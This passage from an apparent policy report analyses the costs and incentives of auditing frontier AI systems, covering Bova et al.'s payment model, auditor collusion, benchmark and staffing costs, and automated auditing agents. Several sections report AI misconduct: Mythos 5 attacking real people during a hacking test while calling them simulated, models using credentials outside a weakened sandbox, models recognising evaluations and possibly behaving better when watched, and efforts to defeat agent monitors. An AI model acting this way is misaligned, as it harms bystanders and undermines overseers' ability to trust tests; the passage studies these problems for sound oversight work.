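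Bova et al. also tried splitting the money between the two schemes. The system still worked with 10% of the money in bounties, though slightly less well, but high-quality auditing collapsed with 20%. The size of the budget seems to explain most of this result, which Bova et al. take as further evidence against bounties. Putting 10% of the budget of 1.2 into bounties leaves 1.08 for vigilant payments, just above the threshold of 1, while putting in 20% leaves 0.96, which is below it. A government that spent 2 could put 20% into bounties and still have 1.6 left for vigilant payments, so by the backward-induction test the mixture should work.

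### The danger of paying too much

A larger payment makes high-quality auditing more common, but it can also cause overregulation. In Bova et al.'s model, a large enough payment makes high-quality auditing profitable even where companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, so auditors keep catching companies and slowing them down without changing how they behave. With a modest payment, auditors stop doing high-quality auditing in these cases. Bova et al. see this as an advantage over direct government regulation, which in their model never stops.

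It is less clear how large a payment is too large. Suppose both companies are always unsafe. A high-quality auditor catches both 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so its profit is −1 + 0.36g, where g is the payment. A low-quality auditor earns 0, so high quality is more profitable only when g is above about 2.8.

Bova et al., however, describe auditors as making this switch when the payment is 2. By their own payoff table, a high-quality auditor would still lose 0.28 at that payment. Their example also raises the risk of disaster from 0.6 to 0.8, but this can't explain the switch because an auditor's profit doesn't depend on that risk. If they used the detection rate of 0.6 without squaring it, the switch would come at 1.67 and the example would make sense. Either the calculation doesn't match the table or the description of the example is wrong.

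The example is also a poor guide to the dilemma zone because it lies just outside that zone. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the zone ends at a risk of 0.78, so at the example's risk of 0.8, companies would tend to act safely even without an auditor.

None of this changes the main results, because a high-quality auditor loses money among unsafe companies at a payment of 1.2 with or without the square. But it does affect how precisely a government must set the payment, which should be between 1 and 2.8 if the table is right and between 1 and 1.67 if the example is. Nobody has measured the profit gap in dollars, so a government could easily miss the narrower range.

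Overpaying matters less if an AI disaster would badly hurt people outside the company. When Bova et al. include large harms of this kind, overregulation is no longer an important concern and larger payments are easier to justify. For risks that fall mostly on the company, they suggest keeping payments low and adding voluntary safety agreements between companies, which auditors could help enforce.

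### Finding out what auditors missed

The government can take back a payment only if it finds out that an auditor missed something. In the model it always finds out, but in practice it would have to discover problems that a specialist had looked for and missed.

Some problems that an auditor misses become obvious later. If a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, investigators may be able to trace the attack to a weakness that the auditor should have found. But a dangerous ability may go unnoticed for years if nobody uses it, and in the worst case the government would learn of the auditor's mistake from a catastrophe.

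Imperfect monitoring makes the scheme more expensive. Suppose that low-quality auditors catch nothing and the government discovers only half of what they miss. Those auditors then keep half of their payments on average, so the payment has to be larger than 2, instead of 1, to make high quality worthwhile. If the government discovers one failure in ten, the payment has to be larger than 10. The payment level at which overregulation begins rises in the same proportion, so the larger payment needn't cause more overregulation. But the government has to pay this larger amount to every auditor, including the careless ones it fails to identify.

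Bova et al. accept that their scheme needs a government that understands the most advanced AI systems and can monitor companies independently. They also suggest that the government estimate auditors' detection rates, for example by studying how reliable current audits are in related areas of technology. They concede that this estimate might come too late to change course.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) offers a way to do part of this. Its model ranks tests by the severity of the danger they can detect and gives a sensitivity for each level. It then calculates the chance that testers would notice an AI system crossing a given danger threshold. To use the method, a government would first need to know how sensitive the tests were, which is hard to establish for dangers that no system has yet shown.

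Successful auditing could make this even harder, because safer companies would have few incidents from which to judge auditors. Bova et al. suggest judging auditors by how well they spot smaller departures from safety rules, but warn that an auditor could be good at finding these and still miss the serious risks the government cares about.

### Would auditors accept the terms?

Auditors might not want to join a scheme in which one mistake could end their public funding. Bova et al. recognise this and say that governments would have to make the scheme attractive enough to join, partly by supporting new entrants. Their model mostly avoids the problem by assuming that a low-quality auditor earns the same inside the scheme as outside it.

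The table suggests that the problem is worst for high-quality auditors. With a payment of 1.2, a high-quality auditor earns 0.2 if the companies respond by being safe and loses 0.57 if they don't, so it would expect to lose money if it thought the chance of the companies being unsafe was above about 26%. A low-quality auditor never loses money, because it has spent nothing on better detection. The scheme could therefore deter some of the auditors it is meant to support and still attract low-quality ones.

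Fines would give careless auditors something to lose. Bova et al. consider making negligent auditors partly liable for harm that an AI company causes. In their model, a large enough fine eliminated low-quality auditing except where the risks were very low. They think these fines could be much smaller than those needed to influence AI companies, because an auditor doesn't stand to win the huge prize that tempts a company to cut corners.

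*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of government regulators. The regulators were more likely to oversee AI companies when failing to do so did more damage to their own reputation, and less likely when oversight cost more.

Fines could discourage auditors from participating, though. A high-quality auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 misses 40% of unsafe companies, and it might leave the market if it faced a large fine for each one. Bova et al. would protect an auditor that had done everything it could and hadn't misled anyone about how confident they should be. A court or regulator applying that rule would have to judge whether the auditor had used the best methods available, which is close to the judgement about quality that the vigilant payment was meant to avoid.

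### A few powerful companies

When Bova et al. reduced the number of companies to 10, vigilant payments led to fewer high-quality auditors in the dilemma zone, where society needs them, and more of them where the risks were low. They concede that auditing might no longer be enough to protect society from large companies' systems.

Some of this weakness may come from Bova et al.'s method, because chance has more influence over which behaviour spreads in a small group. They acknowledge that large companies may plan ahead instead of copying their peers. In that case, the backward-induction result would apply, and a payment above 1 could work with 10 companies or even two.

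Reducing the number of auditors to 10 made no difference. But the auditors in the model don't compete for clients, and Bova et al. expect a small number of competing auditors to do less high-quality work.

A harder problem is that companies might pay auditors to ignore safety problems. Bova et al. don't model collusion, but under their numbers the incentive could be large. In the paper's units, a company racing against a safe rival gets 50 on average if it is safe and 60 if it is unsafe and its auditor ignores this. The difference of 10 is more than eight times the government's payment of 1.2. The company could give its auditor half of the gain, and both would be much better off even if the government later took the payment back. The company could also offer future contracts or jobs instead of cash.

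Bova et al. reply that a company would struggle to collude with most of its auditors if it had many with overlapping duties, and that a government monitor would make collusion harder to hide. They don't claim to have solved the problem, and they accept that a captured auditor could be worse than none because it would give a false sense of security. Their reply is less reassuring in a field with only a few specialist auditors.

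Another option is to make auditors put up their own money. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes this for people who check add-ons to AI systems for malicious code. Several auditors vote on each add-on, and those who vote dishonestly risk losing a deposit. In the paper's game, honest voting is auditors' only stable choice as long as the deposit is larger than the reward for voting with the majority, and the reward is larger than any bribe. But this result depends on most of the other auditors being honest and competent. Frontier AI auditors who all used the same inadequate test could agree on the wrong answer. In Bova et al.'s example, the deposit would also have to be larger than 10 to outweigh the company's whole gain from cheating, and a small nonprofit might not be able to afford that.

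## What does it cost to build better detection methods?

Bova et al. set the profit gap at 1 in abstract units, so a government can't use it to work out how many dollars to pay. Auditors' budgets, salaries and computing bills give a rough idea of the costs. A serious research team seems to cost around $8 million to $15 million a year, while an additional narrow audit with existing methods might cost less than $100,000 in staff time and computing.

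### Salaries and hiring

METR's pay has risen quickly. Its 2024 tax filing, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists no employee who earned more than $275,000, even with benefits and pay from related organisations. An older METR job listing offered $158,000 to $276,000. In 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000, with the possibility of much more for exceptional researchers, and its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offered $286,000 to $503,000. The minimum for the evaluation job is above the maximum in the older listing, though these are different jobs and some of the rise may reflect seniority.

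METR has to compete for staff with the AI companies it evaluates. Its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", but company shares can be a large part of what an AI company pays, and METR, as a nonprofit, can't offer them. Fortune reports that AI companies often hire away the few people who have both the technical and the governance knowledge for auditing. The companies also want more safety researchers of their own. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires.

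METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was short of talent rather than money. It had about 35 employees at the time, according to Business Standard. Even so, METR said in its report on March to June 2026 that it had recruited researchers from top PhD programmes and moved some of its strongest contractors into full-time jobs.

The shortage matters for public payment because money can't quickly produce experienced evaluators. If a government suddenly paid every careful auditor more, the auditors might spend much of the money outbidding each other for the same few hundred people. Over several years, higher pay could draw researchers from other fields. Bova et al.'s model omits this delay, since any auditor in it can become high-quality by paying the cost.

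### What the budgets measure

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, about half of it ($4.1 million) on salaries. ProPublica's summary doesn't separate research on new methods from work on particular evaluations. It probably also understates a full year's costs, because related organisations paid six of the listed staff another $458,000 in total.

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work: measuring what models can do, assessing risk, and studying how well companies monitor their AI agents. The total, about $15 million, is nearly twice what METR spent in 2024. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. This is over five times its contributions for the whole of 2024, but it isn't a yearly budget,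 since donors often commit money for several years at once.

The increase may be partly due to much greater funding for AI safety in general. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Only part of this money goes to auditing or similar work.

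AVERI's $13 million fundraising target would cover 14 staff for two years, Fortune reports, which works out to about $464,000 per employee per year with all other expenses included. AVERI set out to develop standards and policy rather than to sell audits, so this figure is a poor guide to the cost of running large tests. At the same rate, an organisation of METR's size would cost about $16 million a year.

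Private evaluators have raised similar sums from investors. Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million. *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was already eight times its total for 2025, but gives no dollar amount. Vals has started testing for cybersecurity and other frontier risks, but most of its benchmarks measure how useful a model is at work. Gray Swan, a security company that tests frontier models, also raised $40 million. Eleven recent system cards name it as an evaluator, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*.

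Donors gave METR $71 million because they thought its work was important, and investors gave Vals $40 million because they expect it to earn more later, so none of this money is payment for audits. Vals's growth shows that customers will pay for some independent testing. But a bank choosing a model wants to know which one does its work best, and it can act on the answer straight away. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model would hide its behaviour from its developer.

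### The price of running a test

Axios reported in July 2026 that building tests of models' security skills was becoming prohibitively expensive because bigger tests use more computing power. Published costs for testing AI agents on benchmarks vary widely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. An agent may need dozens of steps to finish each task, and each step costs money.

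*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compiles costs from a public leaderboard of agent tests, where 242 runs cost about $46,000. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) adds costs for tests in which agents do AI research, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) covers long computer tasks. The table shows the cost of running one agent through each test once.

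| Test | Tasks | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (small version) | 50 software problems | $163 at the median, up to $1,600 |
| GAIA | 165 general-assistant questions | $140 at the median, up to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | 7 AI research problems | $140–$840 for hardware alone |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77 long computer tasks | $285–$30,581, depending on the model |

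These benchmarks mostly measure general ability, but tests for dangerous abilities use similar methods and should cost about as much to run. The $30,581 run used GPT-6 Astra, which also solved the most tasks. An auditor can't avoid that expense by testing a cheaper model, because the strongest models most need an audit.

Failed attempts account for most of the cost. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, between 83% and 99% of the money spent on testing each model went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one. Someone choosing a coding assistant could stop these attempts early, but an auditor has more reason to let them run, because a test stopped after ten minutes is weak evidence that a model can't carry out a cyberattack.

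A single evaluation run is weak evidence. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test in which an agent succeeded 60% of the time on one attempt but only 25% of the time when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. Repeating a $40,000 set of evaluations eight times would cost $320,000.

Looking for rare behaviour takes even more repetition. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a share q of runs, the runs are independent, and the auditor always recognises the behaviour. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

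1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the behaviour appears in 1% of runs (q = 1%), the auditor needs 92 runs for a 60% chance of seeing it at least once, which matches the detection rate in Bova et al.'s main example. GPT-6 Astra cost about $397 per task in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, so 92 runs at that price would cost about $37,000. A 95% chance would take 299 runs and cost about $119,000. If the behaviour appeared in only one run in a thousand, even a 60% chance would cost about $364,000. This calculation is simplified, but it shows how a higher detection rate can cost much more even when the test already exists.

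Testing during training, as Apollo Research proposes, would multiply the cost again. Running one benchmark once on each of ten checkpoints, at $30,581 per run, would cost over $300,000. Hugging Face cites research showing that testing every checkpoint of a family of small models could cost more than training them.

Auditors also need computing power to do research. In METR's comparison of AI agents with human engineers, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, more than METR's highest advertised salary. OpenAI calculated these amounts at list prices, which are higher than its own cost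 of running the models but are what an outside auditor without free access would have to pay.

When developers give auditors free access to models, the auditors' budgets understate the resources they use. If a developer donates the tokens, a run that would cost $30,581 at list prices may cost the auditor almost nothing. The auditor's expenses would jump if the developer withdrew the offer. Donated access can also be too limited for thorough work. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to a model and reach its usage limits before they can finish a large evaluation.

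For smaller organisations, money may be a tighter limit than talent. Hugging Face argues that academics, journalists and even government safety institutes now run out of money before they run out of technical ideas. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly constant, but some models cost thousands of dollars to test. It adds that newer agent tests were becoming too expensive for academic groups, which has helped private testing firms grow.

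### Test material and human experts

Before anyone can run a test, someone has to write it, check that it works and find out how well people do on it. Most of this is skilled labour. The Decoder reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for the engineers in its comparison. Contractors who help train AI models earn from $45 an hour for video work to $250 an hour for a dermatologist, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Experts who build safety tests might charge similar rates, although the rarest specialists could charge more.

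FrontierCode, a test of programming ability, took its human authors over 40 hours per task, according to *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026). At $150 an hour, each task would cost over $6,000 and a set of 100 would cost over $600,000.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates a similar total for GDPval, a test of professional work in 44 occupations. It assumes 30 tasks per occupation, five reviewers per task and 109 minutes per review, at the normal wage for each occupation. This gives $566,296, or about $430 per task. The estimate covers only the time spent reviewing the tasks, not writing them, so the true cost was probably higher.

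Auditors can use human results to interpret a model's score. A model that solves a problem that takes an expert eight hours is more worrying than one that solves only ten-minute problems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR drew on about 460 attempts by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who earned bonuses for success and speed. It could use only 286 of them, because in the rest the person failed, broke the rules or worked on a task outside the study.

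Harder tests need more specialised people. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each was paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before starting a task. At $150 an hour, the reading alone would cost between $14,400 and $57,600. That rate could well be too low, because the people best qualified to set a human baseline for frontier research are often those AI companies most want to hire.

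Some tests require expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Canal said the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

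A test with 20 of these flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before EquiStamp paid any staff. A flaw could also lose its value suddenly if somebody else found it and the software's maker fixed it. One frontier AI company told Canal not to worry, since its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save money but could point a capable hacking model at other people's systems.

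### Building a method and using it again

Only part of this spending is innovation cost, which covers writing tasks, recruiting human experts and buying zero-days once for each version of a test. The rest is spent again in every audit on running the test, checking the results and talking to the developer.

RE-Bench, a METR test, shows how much more a test can cost to develop than to run. Its baseline required 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. At $150 an hour, that is as much as $85,000 of expert time. Running a new model through the seven problems once costs at most $840 in hardware, plus the cost of using the model. METR also had to design the problems, so the total development cost was higher.

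When AI writes a test, running it can cost more than building it. *DRFLOW* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work out how to carry out office tasks from company documents, cost about $0.40 to $0.70 per task to build with a language model. Each attempt by an agent cost $3 to $6. Invented documents are good enough for testing office work, but a realistic test of hacking may need real flaws, and a test for deception has to convince a model that may be checking for signs of a test.

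An audit also needs skilled people even if it uses no new methods. METR's $503,000 job partly involves running models through existing tasks, fixing the software when it breaks and checking the results carefully. Not every high salary should therefore be counted as a cost of developing new methods.

Two METR exercises inside AI companies indicate roughly how much labour one narrow assessment takes. In March 2026, METR reported that one employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked for three weeks with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. At $500,000 a year, three weeks of one person's time costs about $29,000, so the OpenAI exercise would have cost about $58,000 in salaries. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, which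 covered only the monitoring systems. The cost estimate leaves out preparation, management and security.

METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* was much bigger, drawing on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the work inside Anthropic. METR had paid to develop some of these methods before the project started. The report's cost depends heavily on whether an accountant spreads that earlier spending over many audits or charges it all to this one.

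The innovation cost recurs when a test becomes saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, and has to be replaced. In 2026, METR described its measure of the length of tasks models can complete, which drew on 460 human attempts, as close to saturation, little more than a year after publishing it. METR was already working on a replacement. A test that costs $600,000 to build costs $200,000 a year if it stays useful for three years, but $600,000 a year if it lasts only one.

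### An illustrative auditor

Suppose an auditor employs 20 researchers at $500,000 each and spends $5 million a year on computing. All of these numbers are illustrative. Its fixed cost is

20 × $500,000 + $5 million = $15 million a year

The salary figure is at the top of METR's advertised range, but it also has to cover benefits and office costs. It is close to AVERI's planned spending per employee. The computing budget allows each researcher $1,000 per working day. If the researchers used AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher and paid list prices, computing would cost $12 million and the total would be $22 million.

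We can treat the $15 million as the cost of keeping detection methods up to date and assume that each audit needs another $100,000. The $100,000 would pay for two extra people for three weeks and one $30,581 benchmark run, with a little left over. A deeper audit would cost more.

| Audits per year | Each audit's share of the $15 million | Full cost per audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3 million | $3.1 million |
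| 20 | $750,000 | $850,000 |
| 100 | $150,000 | $250,000 |

The number of audits affects the full cost per audit more than any plausible saving on a single audit would. Halving the $100,000 would cut the full cost by only 6% at 20 audits a year, while going from 20 audits to 100 would cut it by 71%.

To break even, the auditor has to sell

$15 million ÷ (fee − $100,000)

audits a year. Brundage and colleagues guessed that their most basic level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. If companies paid fees in that range, the auditor would need between 30 and 75 clients. At $1 million it would need 17.

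Today's market looks closer to the top row of the table than the bottom one. METR lists eight evaluations, reviews and tests of monitoring systems between January and early November 2026, all involving OpenAI or Anthropic. Its *Frontier Risk Report* added Google and Meta. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor could reach 100 audits only by examining each one many times a year or by taking on companies with less advanced systems. Vals can spread its costs more easily because any business that uses AI is a possible customer.

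Competition between auditors makes the problem worse. If five auditors split 100 audits equally and each did its own research, they would spend $75 million in total, and the fixed cost per audit would again be $750,000. Bova et al. want many auditors with overlapping duties because that makes collusion harder, but each extra auditor would have to pay for its own research unless the auditors shared their methods.

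A careful auditor that breaks even still earns less than a low-quality auditor that charges the same fee but doesn't spend the $15 million. The difference is $750,000 per audit at 20 audits a year and $150,000 at 100. To remove the gap, companies would have to pay the careful auditor that much extra. If they paid nothing extra, a vigilant payment would have to exceed $750,000 per audit at 20 audits a year, even if the government discovered every failure, and $1.5 million if it discovered only half.

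No audited accounts show whether the real gap is anything like this. Measuring it would require comparing the fees and costs of a careful auditor with those of a superficial one doing similar work. METR's accounts come closest on costs, but they record no revenue from services in 2024. The evidence supports Bova et al.'s claim that careful auditing is expensive, but no careful auditor of frontier AI has published the fees needed to test their further claim that the extra cost exceeds any extra revenue.

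## Are the costs of detection falling?

Some costs are falling. Auditors can now use AI models to do much of the testing of other AI models, and the software for running tests is often free. But each generation of frontier models needs harder tests, which cost more to build.

Three detection costs are easy to confuse. The repeat cost is what an auditor pays to run an existing test again. The frontier cost is what the auditor pays to reach a given detection rate on the newest models. The annual bill is everything the auditor spends on detection in a year, including developing new tests. The repeat cost can fall while the frontier cost and the annual bill both rise.

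### How an automated auditing agent works

An automated auditing agent is an AI system that looks for bad behaviour in another model, the target. One example is Anthropic's open-source tool Petri. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on automated audits, explains that Petri's auditor model generates scenarios, simulates the tools the target would use and talks to the target over many turns.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would lie to cover up a mistake. The researcher describes this in a sentence or two. The auditor model turns the description into a scenario, perhaps an accounting job in which some records have gone missing, and plays the part of the user. If the target, the model being tested, tries to open a file, the auditor makes up the contents, so the test doesn't touch any real files. The auditor can change its approach depending on how the target replies. A judge model then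 grades the transcripts, and the researcher reads the most worrying ones.

Many of these conversations can run at once, which helps when time is short. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

The conversations are also cheap. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for its newest models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the auditor, target and judge together read 300,000 tokens and write 20,000, one scenario would cost $3.20. At that rate, 1,000 scenarios would cost $3,200, about a ninth of what three weeks of a METR researcher's time might cost.

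AI can also check the tests themselves. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in benchmark tasks. The checks cost about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Human review of GDPval, the test of professional work, cost an estimated $430 per task, but that covered five experts checking each one. Such checks are useful because faulty questions are common. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once a standard test of general knowledge, contain errors.

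### How often automated auditors succeed

Researchers can test an auditing agent by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether the agent finds it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its agents, which wasn't told what was wrong with the model, found a planted goal in 13% of its attempts, and that pooling the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%.

Automated auditors do better when given a specific behaviour to look for. Bloom, another Anthropic tool, builds tests for one chosen behaviour at a time. Its tests distinguished a model with a planted quirk from an ordinary model in nine of ten comparisons.

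These success rates may not apply to other models. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an auditing agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent much. Auditors of a real frontier model also have no list of its hidden problems, so they can't calculate what share they found.

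Automated judges also raise false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, an audit of 1,000 harmless scenarios will produce about ten false alarms. A person can read ten transcripts in an afternoon, so checking them adds little to the cost of the audit.

It is harder to judge how much an invented scenario reveals about real use. METR says that in its first *Frontier Risk Report* it gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. It paid more attention to incidents that companies had reported and to cheating in its own tests. Automated auditing may therefore make evidence from invented scenarios very cheap to produce without making it much more convincing.

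METR has found AI more useful for reading large amounts of material. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped the organization conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

### Shared software and cheaper models

Auditors no longer have to write all their own testing software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives away Inspect, a toolkit with standard parts for setting tasks, running models on them and scoring the results. Petri runs on Inspect, and so does Hawk, METR's platform for running large numbers of agent tests in the cloud. METR made Hawk open-source in 2026, and at least one government unit has used it or plans to. In June 2026, AISI released more of the software it uses for its own evaluations.

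When auditors share software, they don't each have to pay to write their own. They can't share test questions as freely, because a developer could train its model on them. So free software mostly lowers the cost of running tests, and each auditor still has to find or write good tests.

Matching the ability of older AI models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of about five to ten a year. This decline can make auditor and judge models cheaper, because the ability of last year's best model may be enough for those jobs.

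Using an older model doesn't reduce the cost of running the target, because an audit of the newest model has to run that model. Prices for the newest models may not fall. Anthropic's newest models cost 60% more per token than Opus 4.7, the model in the benchmark-checking study, which cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The new model could also do something too subtle for an older judge to detect.

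### Why tests wear out faster

A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

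By early 2026, METR was already running short of tasks that the strongest models couldn't do. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee notes that the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), Lee, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Timing two people on every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, or over $300 an hour. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, the cost would be $160,000, but Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on tasks lasting several weeks, since they might have to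 quit their jobs.

If tasks have to grow as fast as the time horizon, the expert time needed after t months is

3,200 × 2^(t ÷ 3.6) hours

After a year, this comes to about 32,000 hours. At $150 an hour, timing people on one set of tasks would cost about $4.8 million instead of $480,000. Auditors will probably look for ways to avoid this cost. METR's November tests already include tasks whose length METR estimated, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Estimating costs less than paying people to do the whole task, but it makes the results less certain.

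Progress inside the AI companies may be faster still. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If tests become obsolete at a proportionally faster rate, one that would have stayed useful for a year now lasts a little over six months.

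AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest test of hacking ability. An OpenAI model solved it the first time AISI used the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI believed the models could probably do more than the test had shown.

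Those five months were useful because AISI learned that the models had a dangerous ability. A test that every model passes is a bigger problem for an auditor trying to show that a model is safe, because the test can no longer show the upper limit of what the model can do. Once everyone accepts that a model can hack a network, auditors can spend less on measuring that ability and more on checking the safeguards around it.

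The annual bill would grow more slowly if AI could also invent the replacement tests. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. This is the best direct evidence that automation has not yet removed the cost of inventing tests. This may soon change, and AI can already help with the engineering. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. An auditor could use agents like these to build a test quickly once a person had thought of it.

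### Models that recognise tests

A longer or harder test won't help much if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

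If an auditor counted only the runs in which the model gave no sign of suspecting a test, 4% of runs would qualify at AISI's rate. A 60% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs requires 92 usable runs, so the auditor would have to run the test 2,300 times. At $397 per run, GPT-6 Astra's average cost on long computer tasks, the bill would rise from about $37,000 to about $913,000. The model might also suspect a test without mentioning it, so even the usable runs could be misleading.

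A model can consider that it might be in a test and then carry on as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. But the auditor often can't tell whether the thought of being tested changed the model's behaviour, which makes good behaviour less reassuring.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even if its reasoning mentions a simulation. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The researchers replayed the situation in simulations, where the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. In many cases it attacked even though, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm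 real people.

Anthropic's own tests show how hard it can be to interpret an improvement. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. An auditor picking scenarios at random would need two for a 60% chance of catching Mythos 5 doing this, but 30 for the same chance with Mythos 5.2.

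The higher detection cost at the frontier may mean that Mythos 5.2 is safer. But the model may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. It voiced that suspicion more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. More runs in the same sandbox would give a more precise figure but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

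### How the three costs can move apart

The table gives an invented example. An auditor carries out 20 audits a year and wants a 60% chance of seeing a dangerous behaviour at least once in each audit. This year the behaviour appears in 1% of runs. Next year's model shows it in only 0.1%, perhaps because it is better at recognising tests. The price of a run falls by 80%. Building a test costs $600,000 in both years, but next year each test lasts only six months, so the auditor needs two.

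| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one run | $100 | $20 |
| Repeat cost: the same 92 runs | $9,200 | $1,840 |
| Runs needed for a 60% chance | 92 | 916 |
| Frontier cost: a 60% chance on the newest model | $9,200 | $18,320 |
| Building new tests | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Annual bill for 20 audits | $784,000 | $1,566,400 |

The repeat cost falls by 80%, but the frontier cost and the annual bill both roughly double. They double even though the assumed price of a run is generous, given that the auditor has to target the newest model.

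The annual bill depends mainly on how often tests need replacing and how much each replacement costs. If the behaviour still appeared in 1% of next year's runs, the frontier cost would fall to $1,840, but the annual bill would rise to about $1.24 million. If AI also halved the cost of building each test, the bill would be about $637,000, less than this year's. Making tests cheaper to build would therefore save this auditor much more than making runs cheaper.

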